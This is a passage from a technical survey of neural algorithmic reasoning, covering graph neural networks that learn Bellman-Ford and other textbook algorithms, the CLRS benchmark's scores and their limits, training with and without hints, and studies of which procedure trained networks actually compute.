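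Wittig and colleagues tested a two-layer network on three steps. Its error score was 1.54 on graphs of 64 nodes and 0.57 on graphs of 1,024 nodes. The error probably fell because many of the larger graphs were denser, so fewer shortest paths needed a third edge. A three-layer network trained on three steps had an error score of 0.0075 on the 64-node graphs. Running the two-layer network twice to get four steps gave an error score of 0.0040.

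Running the network repeatedly is the natural way to handle long paths, but the tests stopped at three passes. A path of 999 edges would take 500 passes of a two-step network. If each pass made every stored distance 0.36% too long, about the size of the error that Nerem and colleagues measured, a distance found early would end up about six times its true value. If the errors went in both directions, they might largely cancel. Rounding after every step, as in the binary networks of Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues, would remove the errors if they were small enough.

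The theorems also assume that the network's loss is already close to the minimum. They don't prove that gradient descent will reach such a loss, which Wittig and colleagues list as an open problem. This limitation is less serious for Bellman-Ford because the minimum is known, so one can compute the loss after training and check whether the guarantee applies, without testing the network on large graphs.

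The choice of training graphs is harder to do without. The paths work because their designers knew the algorithm and could isolate each number that the network had to get right. Some even start partway through the algorithm, with the distances from the first round already filled in. Xu, Zhang and colleagues trained shortest-path networks on more ordinary graphs and found that they extrapolated best from graphs of intermediate density and worse from very sparse or very dense ones. Paths are about as sparse as connected graphs can be, so training on them probably works because the penalty rules out the other ways of fitting them. The CLRS benchmark trains networks on random graphs without such a penalty and tests them on graphs of 64 nodes, so these theorems don't cover its results, even for networks with the right aggregator.

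## The CLRS benchmark and what its scores measure

The guarantees for Bellman-Ford rest on training sets designed for that one algorithm. To find out whether a structural match also helps in ordinary training, researchers need many algorithms, random data and a common scoring rule. Before 2022, research groups chose their own algorithms, encodings and tests, so their results were hard to compare. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduced CLRS-30, a set of thirty algorithms from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*. CLRS stands for Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein, who wrote the textbook.

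### Thirty algorithms as graphs

Veličković and colleagues started from 94 algorithms and data structures. They left out NP-hard problems, because they wanted reliable correct answers for large inputs, and problems whose answer is a number, because the score would depend on how a network represents numbers. They also left out algorithms that need more memory than fits on the input's objects. This rule excludes merge sort, and it would exclude the knapsack table of the second section, which has a column for every capacity. The selection favours GNNs, since every remaining algorithm can keep its state on nodes, pairs of nodes or the whole graph.

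Twelve of the CLRS benchmark's thirty algorithms are graph algorithms, including Bellman-Ford and Floyd-Warshall. The benchmark lists only three under dynamic programming: matrix chain order, longest common subsequence and optimal binary search trees. The rest sort, search, schedule, match strings or solve small geometry problems.

CLRS represents every input as a set of nodes. A list to be sorted has one node per item, and a string has one node per character. Each piece of data belongs to a node, a pair of nodes, or the whole graph. It can be a number, a category, a yes-or-no mark, a mark on exactly one node, or a pointer to a node. Each node is also labeled with its position in the input, as a number between 0 and 1.

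For Bellman-Ford, the answer is a pointer from each node to the node before it on the shortest path. In the four-node example from the first section, c points to a, a to b, b to s, and s to itself. A network whose distances were all 20% too long would still give these pointers, so a CLRS score cannot be compared with the distance errors in the previous section.

The benchmark also supplies hints for every step. For Bellman-Ford, these are the current distances, the current pointers and a mark on each node reached so far. Veličković and colleagues shortened the hint sequences so that, where possible, one round of message passing is enough to get from each hint to the next. For example, textbook insertion sort moves an item back one place at a time, but the hints show only where it ends up, because a GNN can compare the item with all the others at once. The designers therefore adapted the algorithms,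 to some extent, to the networks they were testing.

The standard network has three parts. An encoder turns the input and the current hints into vectors. The processor, usually a GNN layer, updates these vectors. A decoder predicts the next hints, which go back into the encoder, and predicts the answer after the last step. Researchers can make controlled comparisons by replacing only the processor. At test time the network uses its own predicted hints, but in the standard setup the benchmark still supplies the correct number of steps.

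The original training set has 1,000 runs of each algorithm on inputs of 16 nodes. The test set has 32 runs of each algorithm on inputs of 64 nodes, with more runs for algorithms whose answer belongs to the whole graph. The score is usually the share of individual predictions, such as pointers, that are correct.

### Matrix chain order from input to answer

Matrix chain order asks in which order to multiply a chain of matrices. The order doesn't affect the product, but it can greatly affect the work, because multiplying a p × q matrix by a q × r matrix takes pqr multiplications of numbers. Let matrix i have p_{i−1} rows and p_i columns. The cheapest way to multiply matrices i to j costs

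$$m[i][j] = \min_{i \le k < j}\big(m[i][k] + m[k+1][j] + p_{i-1}\,p_k\,p_j\big),$$

where k is the last matrix of the left-hand group and a single matrix costs nothing. Veličković and colleagues use three matrices, of sizes 10 × 30, 30 × 5 and 5 × 60.

| Range | Split after matrix | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 10 × 30 × 5 = 1,500 |
| 2 to 3 | 2 | 30 × 5 × 60 = 9,000 |
| 1 to 3 | 1 | 9,000 + 10 × 30 × 60 = 27,000 |
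| 1 to 3 | 2 | 1,500 + 10 × 5 × 60 = 4,500 |

The best order multiplies the first two matrices first. In the benchmark, each matrix is a node and each range is a pair of nodes. The hints show the table filling from short ranges to long ones. Each pair has a count of scalar multiplications, a pointer to the best split and a mark showing whether the algorithm has reached it. The answer is the set of final pointers, so the pair (1, 3) points to matrix 2.

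Matrix-chain multiplication, like Floyd-Warshall, needs pair states and a message that combines two pairs. The match is less exact, though, because the right-hand range starts at k + 1 instead of k, and the message module has to learn a product of three numbers, which is not linear.

### The published averages

In the 2022 baselines, the message-passing network (MPNN) connected every node to every other and took the maximum over messages. In the figures that Yu and colleagues reprint, its average score was 96.6% on new inputs of 16 nodes but only 51.0% on inputs of 64. The PGN, which sends messages only along edges that the inputs and hints mark as relevant, did best at 64 nodes, with 52.3%.

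Later that year, *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner*, by Ibarz and colleagues, reported that Triplet-GMPNN averaged 76.0% over the thirty tasks. The paper's headline figure is 74.1%, which is the average over the eight types of algorithm. Ibarz and colleagues also trained a single processor on all thirty algorithms, with a separate encoder and decoder for each, and it roughly matched the specialized networks on average. In 2024, Bohde and colleagues averaged 82.9% with G-ForgetNet, a network that discards its old vectors at every step.

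FloydNet brought the average to 96.64% in 2026. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, reported three higher averages in November for a network that also keeps a vector for every pair but trains without hints:

- 97.04% with a separate network for each task.
- 97.20% with one network for all thirty tasks.
- 97.98% with a choice between two versions of the network for each task.

The table shows the dynamic programs and the two shortest-path algorithms. FloydNet appears twice because Yu and colleagues trained it once on the benchmark's fixed training set and once on unlimited newly generated examples.

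| Task | Deep Sets | MPNN | PGN | Triplet-GMPNN | FloydNet, fixed data | FloydNet, fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix chain order | 78.4% | 79.8% | 83.9% | 91.7% | 89.2% | 91.5% |
| Longest common subsequence | 50.1% | 53.2% | 56.8% | 80.5% | 91.7% | 95.7% |
| Optimal binary search tree | 69.7% | 62.2% | 71.0% | 73.8% | 78.0% | 82.9% |
| Bellman-Ford | 51.3% | 92.0% | 93.0% | 97.4% | 94.1% | 100% |
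| Floyd-Warshall | 7.2% | 26.7% | 28.8% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| All thirty tasks | 43.4% | 51.0% | 52.3% | 76.0% | 90.1% | 96.6% |

Small differences between averages mean little. A 12-point change on a single task could produce the gap between 96.64% and 97.04%, and FloydNet's score on quickselect, which finds the k-th smallest item of a list, has a standard deviation of 8 points over three runs. Published scores for the same network also differ. Ibarz and colleagues report that Triplet-GMPNN scores 88.3% on finding articulation points, the nodes whose removal disconnects a graph, while Yu and colleagues list 91.0%. *Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners* (2023) gives 68.2%, from five runs with a standard deviation of 34 points.

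Choices made after seeing test scores can also raise an average. Ten of FloydNet's thirty scores come from runs with hints, and without hints it averages 94.81%. Mohsenvand settled on the 97.04% design after scoring earlier designs on the official test inputs, and therefore added a second, newly generated test set. For the 97.98% average, Mohsenvand revised the settings of four tasks after seeing results. The settings first registered would have given 94.77%. About a quarter of a point of the shared network's 97.20% comes from a change in how the scheduling task presents its deadlines.

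### Better structure or better training

The 2022 baselines allow the fairest test of algorithmic alignment, because they share their encoders, hints and training data and differ only in the processor. In the Deep Sets processor, no node receives messages from any other. The graph attention network (GAT) takes a weighted average of messages, and the MPNN takes a maximum, which is closest to what a shortest-path algorithm needs. Their scores follow the same order:

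| Task | Deep Sets | GAT | MPNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman-Ford | 51.3% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| Dijkstra | 36.1% | 58.0% | 91.5% |
| Shortest paths in acyclic graphs | 73.2% | 81.1% | 96.2% |

Veličković and colleagues also tried replacing the maximum with a sum, which did worse on every task. These results support alignment for the algorithms it describes best. However, GAT's messages are also simpler than the MPNN's, so the aggregator isn't the only difference between the two models.

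The order does not hold on the four sorting algorithms, where the MPNN averaged 11.8%, Deep Sets 39.6%, and a memory network, which treats the edges as a memory that each node can look up, 71.5%. The MPNN had scored above 94% on all four at the training size. Its messages evidently let it fit lists of 16 items in ways that didn't carry over to lists of 64.

A model can also score high without learning much of the algorithm. Deep Sets, which doesn't pass messages between nodes, gets 78.4% on matrix chain order. In about half of the ordered pairs of matrices, the second matrix comes before the first, so the pair isn't a range and a constant answer is probably enough. A better processor can therefore raise the score much less on matrix chain order than on Floyd-Warshall, where Deep Sets gets 7.2%.

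Much of the progress after 2022 came from training. Ibarz and colleagues changed several things that have nothing to do with matching an algorithm's steps:

- They stopped feeding the network correct hints during training. The baselines had received them half of the time, although none are available at test time. In an experiment that removed the improvements one after another from the network trained on all thirty tasks, this change had the largest effect.
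- They generated new examples throughout training, with between 4 and 16 nodes and varying numbers of edges.
- They replaced the evenly spaced positions of the nodes with random ones in the same order. With even spacing, a network could learn where the pattern starts in a string-matching input and then fail when the lengths changed.

*A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner* reports that "the same improvements" raised the PGN's average over the eight types from 50.8% to 69.3%, compared with 74.1% for Triplet-GMPNN. The paper doesn't specify whether the improved PGN also received the triple messages and the gate. If it didn't, about four fifths of the gain from the original PGN to Triplet-GMPNN came from changes that don't alter the processor's structure.

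Yu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with FloydNet by changing only the supply of training data. Fresh data raised the average score from 90.1% to 96.6%, the score on the Knuth-Morris-Pratt string matcher from 27% to 99%, and the score on Floyd-Warshall from 81% to 96%. A low score can therefore come from too few examples even if the structure is suitable.

Mohsenvand found a similar case in strongly connected components, groups of nodes that can all reach one another along directed edges. In most of its errors, the network identified the right component but chose the wrong node to represent it. The errors involved components that edges from the rest of the graph enter at several nodes. Such components are rare in small random graphs, and adding training graphs with many of them raised the score to 98.2%. Mohsenvand also used saved copies of the network to find small graphs on which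 their outputs differed. Adding those graphs to the training data raised the score from 90.0% to 97.1%.

Training does not explain all the differences in scores, however. Even with the fixed data, FloydNet beat the PGN by 53 points on Floyd-Warshall and 35 on longest common subsequence, both of which keep their state on pairs. On Bellman-Ford, which needs only node states, it beat the PGN by one point. Alignment predicts this pattern, although FloydNet could have gained at most seven points over the PGN on Bellman-Ford.

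FloydNet is also far larger than the PGN, but Mohsenvand's results make it less likely that size explains the gain. The separate networks have fewer than 200,000 parameters each, compared with at least 20 million for FloydNet, and their average score is slightly higher. Both designs keep a vector for every pair from one step to the next, and both had plentiful training data. Triplet-GMPNN also had plentiful data and triple messages, but it carries only node vectors from step to step. Any information about pairs has to pass through the predicted hints, which may be why it scored only 48.5% on Floyd-Warshall.

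The evidence for an exact match in the aggregator is weaker. *Latent Space Representations* replaced Triplet-GMPNN's maximum with a softmax, which gives larger values more weight, and the Bellman-Ford score went from 98.68% to 98.80%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. However, a softmax can approximate a maximum, so the experiment compares two similar operations.

### Correct pointers and correct answers

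The CLRS score counts each prediction separately, but an algorithm's answer is useful only if the predictions are consistent with one another. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (Schutz, Darvariu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes node accuracy, the share of correct labels, from graph accuracy, the share of graphs in which every label is correct. The paper notes that a single wrong pointer can invalidate all the paths in a graph. In the four-node example, suppose b points to c instead of s. Three of the four pointers are still correct, so node accuracy is 75%. But the pointers now lead from c to a to b and back to c, and none of these three nodes has a path to the source.

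Triplet-GMPNN's 97.4% on Bellman-Ford corresponds to 1.7 wrong pointers per graph of 64 nodes. If errors were independent, it would get the whole graph right only 18% of the time:

$$0.974^{64} \approx 0.18$$

The same node accuracy can result from errors spread so evenly that every graph contains one, or so concentrated that 97% of the graphs have no errors. The problem is worse for Floyd-Warshall, because the answer has a pointer for each of the 4,096 ordered pairs of nodes. FloydNet's 96.2% accuracy leaves about 156 wrong pointers per graph on average.

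Measured graph accuracies are much lower than node accuracies. Schutz and colleagues cite 2025 work by Kujawa and colleagues in which networks struggled to get even half of the larger graphs completely right. But the two measures agree when a score is perfect. FloydNet scores 100% in all three runs on 13 tasks, including Bellman-Ford, so it got every test input for those tasks entirely right.

CLRS can also mark correct answers as wrong when a problem has more than one. Breadth-first search, which explores a graph outwards from a source, may reach a node through any of several neighbours. In a graph of 64 nodes with half of all possible edges, a node two steps from the source has about 15 equally good predecessors. CLRS accepts only one, which depends on the nodes' positions. Most networks score above 98% on breadth-first search, so they evidently learn this convention. On depth-first search,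 a network that explored the graph in a different but valid order would get a low score. The problem rarely arises with Bellman-Ford, because its edge weights are random decimals and two paths almost never have the same length.

Schutz and colleagues avoid both weaknesses by treating an algorithm as a series of decisions. At each step, their network (GNARL) selects a node, or several nodes in a row if the algorithm works on edges. Fixed code then updates the state and restricts the next choice to permitted nodes. This can guarantee a valid solution, and any correct solution can count. But the network has less to learn, because it decides only where to apply an update that the researchers supply. A high score therefore does not show that a network can learn a step such as adding a distance to an edge weight.

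### More nodes without longer paths

The CLRS test inputs have four times as many nodes as the training inputs, but they don't always require a longer computation. Most of the graph tasks use random graphs with half of all possible edges. In such a graph of 64 nodes, the probability that two given nodes have no common neighbour is 0.75⁶², less than one in 50 million. Breadth-first search therefore almost always finishes in two rounds on the test graphs, whereas some of the 16-node training graphs need a third. This may help explain how Deep Sets reaches 98.6% on breadth-first search without passing messages between nodes, since its decoder can still compare pairs of nodes.

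Weighted shortest paths have more edges, because several light edges can weigh less in total than one heavy edge. Even so, Mohsenvand found that the deepest paths in the official Bellman-Ford test graphs have only four to seven edges. A path in a 16-node training graph can have up to 15. The official score therefore can't distinguish a network that handles paths of any length from one that stops after a fixed number of steps.

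To separate the two, Mohsenvand trained four versions of the network on eleven tasks, one run each, and tested them on chain-shaped graphs that also had 64 nodes. Their Bellman-Ford scores ranged from 50.9% to 96.8%. In these graphs, 49% of the nodes have no path from the source, and the correct answer for those nodes is to point to themselves. The weakest version therefore did little better than a network that made every node point to itself would. The same version scored 77.3% on graphs of 256 nodes, where some paths had more than 200 edges.

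SALSA-CLRS, a 2023 benchmark by Minder and colleagues, has fewer tasks than CLRS and uses sparse, much larger graphs. Yu and colleagues used a similar test, training on 16-node graphs and testing on random 160-node graphs. The table shows node accuracies for networks trained without hints.

| Network | Breadth-first search | Depth-first search | Dijkstra | Minimum spanning tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
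| Recurrent GNN | 99.5% | 18.7% | 76.0% | 66.6% |
| PGN | 99.5% | 29.9% | 97.2% | 84.6% |
| FloydNet | 100% | 60.6% | 99.3% | 97.6% |

On Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest paths from one source and needs only node states, the PGN scores within about two points of FloydNet. Depth-first search is still difficult for all of these networks. A version of FloydNet trained with hints gets 100% on it at 64 nodes but 26.4% at 160, so even a perfect official score doesn't show that a network has learned a procedure that works at any size.

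*The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* (2024) instead represents runs of the same thirty algorithms as text, and its generator can draw inputs from any chosen distribution. The researchers fine-tuned several language models to execute all the algorithms. A language model first has to work out from the text which numbers belong together, whereas the graph networks in CLRS-30 get that information from the encoding. Language models can also avoid executing the algorithms themselves. Yu and colleagues point to a 2024 evaluation in which ChatGPT solved CLRS tasks by writing Python programs. The computer then runs the algorithm, and the score measures whether the model can write it as code.

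## Training on answers alone, and which algorithm the network then runs

Many of the networks that score well on CLRS have a structure that matches the algorithm to some degree, and were also trained with hints that show its intermediate states. Algorithmic alignment concerns only the structure, but a test score reflects the hints too. The theorem of Xu and colleagues also assumes correct labels for every step. Training on answers alone shows how well the structure works without hints, though the network can then learn to reach the answers by a procedure other than the textbook's.

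### Learning from every step

Veličković, Ying and colleagues (2020) trained a GNN on every step of two graph algorithms in *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms*. The network learned breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford together. At each step, it received each node's distance so far and a mark for whether breadth-first search had reached the node. It had to predict the next values and each node's predecessor on the shortest path, while a separate module predicted whether the algorithm had finished. CLRS later adopted a similar scheme, in which the loss adds the errors at every step to the error in the answer:

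$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \sum_t \mathcal{L}_{\text{hint}}^{(t)}$$

The graphs had 20 nodes in training and up to 100 in testing. On the largest graphs, the network predicted the right predecessor for about nine in ten nodes with a maximum aggregator, but for fewer than half with a sum or an average. All the versions had the same labels, so the hints did not make up for an aggregator poorly suited to Bellman-Ford.

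Hints are attractive because they provide more labels and show where an error began. In the four-node example from the first section, the answer consists of four distances, while the three rounds of Bellman-Ford supply twelve. If c's final distance is wrong, the labels for each round show when it went wrong. For depth-first search, the hints include each node's colour, which marks it as unvisited, discovered or finished, and the times at which the search discovered and finished it (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2026, *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction*). Huang and colleagues still train on such labels, but found that networks do better if they also have to recover the current state from its encoding.

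### Removing the hints

Early results without hints were mixed. In *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks*, Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues (2023) trained three processors on all thirty CLRS tasks. Mohsenvand calculates that choosing the best of the three for each task gives an average of 63.2%. In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning without Intermediate Supervision*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023) raised the score of an earlier network without hints from 80.5% to 86.0% on a subset of 18 tasks. Their network keeps a learned value for every edge and passes it from one step to the next, so it can retain information about pairs of nodes without predicting hints.

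Yu and colleagues trained FloydNet both with and without hints. Nine of the thirty runs with hints ran out of memory, which leaves 21 tasks to compare. The table shows ten of them.

| Task | With hints | Without hints |
|---|---|---|
| Binary search | 24.7% | 94.5% |
| Floyd-Warshall | 64.2% | 96.2% |
| Quickselect | 52.6% | 80.3% |
| Segment intersection | 79.1% | 99.9% |
| Bellman-Ford | 99.6% | 100% |
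| Maximum subarray | 86.2% | 80.6% |
| Matrix chain order | 91.5% | 85.2% |
| Optimal binary search tree | 82.9% | 74.5% |
| Longest common subsequence | 95.7% | 86.1% |
| Depth-first search | 100% | 75.1% |

The average over the 21 tasks is about five points higher without hints. Seven tasks gained more than a point without them, six lost more than a point, and the other eight hardly changed, although Yu and colleagues write that removing hints improves most tasks. Predicting hints takes memory, so the networks with hints had only 8 layers, compared with 32 to 80 for those without. The comparison therefore can't show that the hints themselves lowered the average.

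Results on graphs of 160 nodes are stronger evidence against hints, because other networks also did worse with them. On Dijkstra's algorithm, hints lowered FloydNet's score by 24 points, the PGN's by 5 and a recurrent GNN's by 51. On minimum spanning trees, they lowered the same three networks' scores by 9 to 59 points.

Hints may hurt because they tie a parallel network to a sequential procedure. Floyd-Warshall adds intermediate nodes one at a time. A network that tries them all at once doesn't need the shortest distances restricted to the nodes added so far, but hint training penalizes it for not producing them. On a 64-node graph, it must also follow 64 stages, while path doubling needs six rounds. Similarly, textbook binary search repeatedly halves an interval and the hints track the interval's ends, but a network can compare the target with every item at once and find its position in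 one round.

The tasks that benefited from hints fit this explanation. In matrix chain order, the minimum number of multiplications for a range of matrices is the same whatever order the algorithm fills the table in, so the hint is useful to a parallel network too. The same holds for optimal search trees and longest common subsequences. Hints made almost no difference for Bellman-Ford, whose rounds already match those of a GNN. But this explanation came after the results, and the difference in depth could have produced part of the pattern.

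Depth-first search is sequential, so a network with a fixed number of layers may have too few steps to finish it. Mohsenvand tested this with a network that applies one block of layers in a loop, trained without hints. With eight loops at test time, it predicted 73.0% of the parents correctly. When Mohsenvand trained it with more loops and ran it for as many loops as the graph has nodes, it averaged 86.8%. A later version that stores yes-or-no bits and compares node positions directly scored 100%, still without hints. At least some of the apparent benefit of hints on this task therefore comes from extra computation and a suitable way of storing the state.

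Removing the matching structure hurt performance more. Mohsenvand gave the network one vector per item instead of one per pair of items, and again trained it on answers alone. The average score over the thirty tasks fell from 98.4% to 76.8%. On 12 tasks, including breadth-first search, Bellman-Ford and sorting, the two versions scored within half a percentage point of each other. On the other 18, which include all-pairs shortest paths, spanning trees and the dynamic programs, the average fell from 97.4% to 61.3%. The test used only one seed, and six of the pair network's scores include some built-in arithmetic. Still, the losses were largely on the tasks where alignment predicts them, those whose algorithms combine two pairs through a third item.

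### Three ways attention fails on larger inputs

A network trained only on small inputs can get every answer right and still fail on large ones because of how it combines candidates. In attention, a temperature T, which divides the scores before they become weights, controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the best candidates. If the right candidate beats n others by a margin Δ, its weight is

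$$\frac{1}{1 + n\,e^{-\Delta/T}}$$

With Δ/T = 4, the right candidate gets 78% of the weight against 15 other candidates but only 5% against 1,000. To keep at least half the weight against n others, it needs Δ/T to be at least ln n, so a margin that was large enough in training becomes too small on larger inputs. Mohsenvand calls this dispersion and distinguishes it from two other problems, which need different remedies.

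The card game SET shows dispersion in isolation. Each card has four attributes, and three cards form a set if each attribute is either the same on all three or different on all three. A network is given one card in hand and several on the table, and must determine whether two of the table cards complete a set. Eight table cards form 28 pairs, and 364 form about 66,000. Six networks trained on eight table cards averaged 72.0% accuracy on tables of 364, and three of them did no better than guessing. Mohsenvand then kept the trained weights but used only the best-scoring pair instead of a weighted average over all pairs, as attention does when T approaches zero. Accuracy rose to 99.8%, which shows that the networks had learned good scores and that the averaging had caused most of the errors.

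Taking the best candidate doesn't help if the scores are slightly wrong. In maximum retrieval, each item has one of ten classes and a priority between 0 and 1, and the network has to name the class of the item with the highest priority. Mohsenvand's softmax networks learned scores that rise with priority, but each class also had its own small offset. The highest and lowest offsets differed by 0.002 to 0.006. With 16 items, the top two priorities are on average 0.06 apart, so these offsets rarely matter. With 4,096 items, the average gap is 0.00024, and the network often picks an item because of its class. Even at zero temperature, these networks were right on only 36.3% of the 4,096-item sets, which Mohsenvand calls a failure of resolution.

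The remaining problem is carried error, which affects networks that run in a loop. Small errors in the network's state accumulate from one loop to the next. On depth-first search, one such network scored the right parent about 15 points above the best wrong one at the depths it had seen in training. Deeper in the search tree, carried error shrank this margin to between −0.6 and 4.4, where a negative margin means the network picks the wrong parent.

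Mohsenvand's "cold attention" layer has a remedy for each:

- Against dispersion, it works at zero temperature and keeps only the best score and the number of candidates that share it.
- Against resolution errors, it compares the input numbers directly instead of learning a score for each.
- Against carried error, it rebuilds its state in every loop from the input and a set of yes-or-no bits, so no real-valued state remains to drift.

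For each pair of items i and j, the layer considers every middle item k. It counts the middle items that pass two learned yes-or-no tests:

$$N(i,j) = \sum_k A(i,k)\,B(k,j)$$

On the four-node graph, suppose both tests check for an edge. The count for the pair (s, c) is 2, because both a and b lie on a two-edge route from s to c. A second count, which tests for edges in the reverse direction, is 0. The layer passes on only two bits about these counts: whether the first is larger and whether they are equal. These comparisons have no slope for gradient descent to follow, so training uses the exact bits to compute the answer and the slope of a smooth curve to adjust the weights.

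For maximum retrieval, a smaller network of the same kind counts, for each item, how many others have a higher priority, then picks the item with the lowest count. It was trained on sets of 5 to 16 items, and the table compares accuracies on sets of 4,096.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Published softmax network | 22.6% |
| Best earlier method | 62.7% |
| Direct comparisons, soft counting | 42% |
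| Same weights, read at zero temperature | at least 99.96% |
| Direct comparisons, trained at zero temperature | at least 99.95% |

The network in the last row kept its accuracy at or above 99.95% with all ten seeds on sets of up to 16,384 items, a thousand times the largest training set. Its only errors were on sets whose two highest priorities were too close for the computer to distinguish. This is strong evidence that the method of combining candidates can determine whether a learned rule carries over to larger inputs. But the network receives the result of every comparison between two priorities as an input, and it only has to learn that a higher-priority rival counts whatever its class. The architecture supplies the non-linear step, as the minimum aggregator does in the shortest-path theorems.

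On CLRS, the fully cold network solved every test input on 9 of the 12 tasks that depend only on comparisons and don't need path lengths. Shortest paths also require addition, which Mohsenvand built in as

$$R(u,v) \leftarrow \min\Big(R(u,v),\ \min_k \big(R(u,k) + W(k,v)\big)\Big)$$

where R is the best route length so far, W is an edge weight, and learned tests decide which k to include. This is the relaxation step applied to every source at once. Mohsenvand therefore treats the perfect Bellman-Ford score of this version as a ceiling and not as something the network learned.

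### The optimal search tree

One dynamic program resisted training even though its recurrence is short. A binary search tree stores keys so that each comparison sends the search left or right. If people look up some keys more often than others, the best tree puts the common keys near the top. Let p_j be the probability of a search for key j and q_j the probability of a search that falls between keys j and j + 1. For the keys from i to j, the total probability w and the lowest expected cost e are

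$$w[i][j] = w[i][j-1] + p_j + q_j$$

$$e[i][j] = w[i][j] + \min_{i \le r \le j}\big(e[i][r-1] + e[r+1][j]\big)$$

Here r is the key at the root. Reaching anything below the root takes one more comparison, so each range adds its total probability w.

In one example, every search is for one of three keys, A, B or C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The two-key ranges have costs of 0.7 for A and B and 0.6 for B and C.

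| Root | Left subtree | Right subtree | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| C | 0.7 | 0 | 1.7 |

The balanced tree, with B at the root, is the worst of the three, so a network can't do well just by choosing the middle key.

Mohsenvand's network with real-valued states scored 82.7% on this task when trained on answers alone, close to FloydNet's 82.9% with hints. To locate the difficulty, Mohsenvand wrote the recurrence into the cold network as a fixed program that considers every possible root. Training still had to learn how to read off the answer, and the result was exact. In another version, the arithmetic was still built in, but training also had to learn which roots to consider (the correct rule is all of them), and accuracy reached only 74.6%. The architecture can therefore represent the algorithm, but training failed to find it even with most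 of it in place.

Mohsenvand also searched for the recurrence without a neural network. A small grammar of possible recurrences contained 219,672 programs, and the search ran each one on 200 training inputs. Six gave the right root for every range. All six were versions of the textbook program, and they were also right on all 66,560 ranges in the official test. The search took three seconds. In a grammar about six times as large, 12 programs fitted, also versions of the textbook program.

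Mohsenvand concludes that gradient descent does not find this recurrence from answers alone. The experiments support this for the networks and training methods tested, but they don't prove it is impossible. The 200 inputs were enough only because the grammar, which Mohsenvand wrote knowing the answer, excluded nearly everything else. A network can represent far more functions than the grammar, so many wrong ones may fit the answers on the same inputs. Training without hints can still work on some dynamic programs over ranges, since the same real-valued network scored 99.8% on matrix chain order. Optimal search trees need a second table for the total probabilities, which may be part of the difficulty, but the experiments don't test this.

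The networks failed at string matching for a different reason. The task requires a running count, but the cold layer passes on only comparisons between counts. When Mohsenvand supplied the count as a fixed program, all six networks solved the task exactly. A better training method could help with optimal search trees, but none can fix string matching, because the network has nowhere to store the count.

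### Correct answers from a different procedure

A network that gives the right answers may still not run the algorithm that produced its labels. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "algorithmic alignment gap". A network's structure limits what it can easily compute, but what it actually computes depends on its trained weights. The paper proposes closing the gap by starting from weights that implement a known algorithm and limiting how far training can move them. This keeps the algorithm recognizable, but only because the researchers chose it in advance.

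Training with hints does not reliably make the network learn the intended algorithm either. In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) trained the standard CLRS network on insertion sort with hints. Insertion sort goes through the items from left to right and moves each one into its place among those already sorted. Over 1,000 training steps, the error in the final answer fell sharply, but the error in the hints barely changed.

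Mylonas and Spyropoulos then applied the network's output decoder after every step instead of only at the end. They used 64 lists of 16 items and counted how many decoded to a fully sorted list after each step.

| After step | Network's state decodes to a sorted list | Insertion sort has finished |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 of 64 | 0 |
| 3 | 13 of 64 | 0 |
| 4 | 32 of 64 | 0 |
| 10 | 52 of 64 | 0 |

Insertion sort finished at step 14 on five of the lists and at step 15 on the rest. A network that had half the lists in order by step 4 can't have been inserting items one at a time. The shortcut suits this architecture because the answer to a sorting task in CLRS is a pointer from each item to the one before it in sorted order, which is the largest of the smaller items. When every item receives messages from every other, a maximum aggregator can find that item in a single round. The study covers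 only one algorithm and a short training run, and longer training might have made the hints match the algorithm's steps more closely.

To make a network follow insertion sort, Mylonas and Spyropoulos had to restrict it much further. Their new network connects only neighbouring items, handles value swaps separately, and rounds each node's state to one of a few discrete roles after every step. Trained on lists of 16 items with extra labels for the state of the algorithm's inner loop, it sorted every test list of 64 and 128 items correctly. Without those labels, it failed even on lists of 16. The restrictions weren't enough to make the network learn the right procedure, though they made the procedure exact once it was learned.

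Looking inside a network can give a more direct answer. He, Jenne and colleagues (2026), in *MINAR*, built a tool that searches a trained GNN for a circuit, a small set of connections that accounts for its behaviour. The tool runs the network on a graph and on a corrupted copy in which every edge weight is zero and the source's starting value has changed places with everyone else's. For each connection from neuron i to neuron j, it estimates how much the output would change if neuron i's value z_i came from the corrupted run:

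$$\text{score}(i,j) = (z_i' - z_i)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \psi_j}$$

Here z_i′ is the value in the corrupted run, and the derivative measures how strongly neuron j affects the difference between the two outputs. The tool averages the scores over nodes and graphs, then builds the circuit from complete paths from input to output that contain the highest-scoring connections.

He and colleagues applied this tool to a GNN that they had trained with the method of Nerem and colleagues. Out of 18,240 connections, the tool recovered the ten that the theory predicts for two steps of Bellman-Ford. This is a favourable case, because the method's sparsity penalty and training graphs are designed to rule out every other solution. Even so, the network generalized to large graphs well before training had pruned a larger circuit down to those ten connections.

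He and colleagues also studied a second network, trained on Bellman-Ford and breadth-first search together, the same pair that Veličković, Ying and colleagues had taught their GNN in 2020. They found that breadth-first search in this second network relied on the shortest-path distance. Every unreached node stores the placeholder distance 1,000, so the network can identify reached nodes by their lower distances, without a separate search. Good scores on both algorithms can therefore come from one computation that serves two outputs. He and colleagues found a similar reuse of components in a network trained on seven CLRS tasks.

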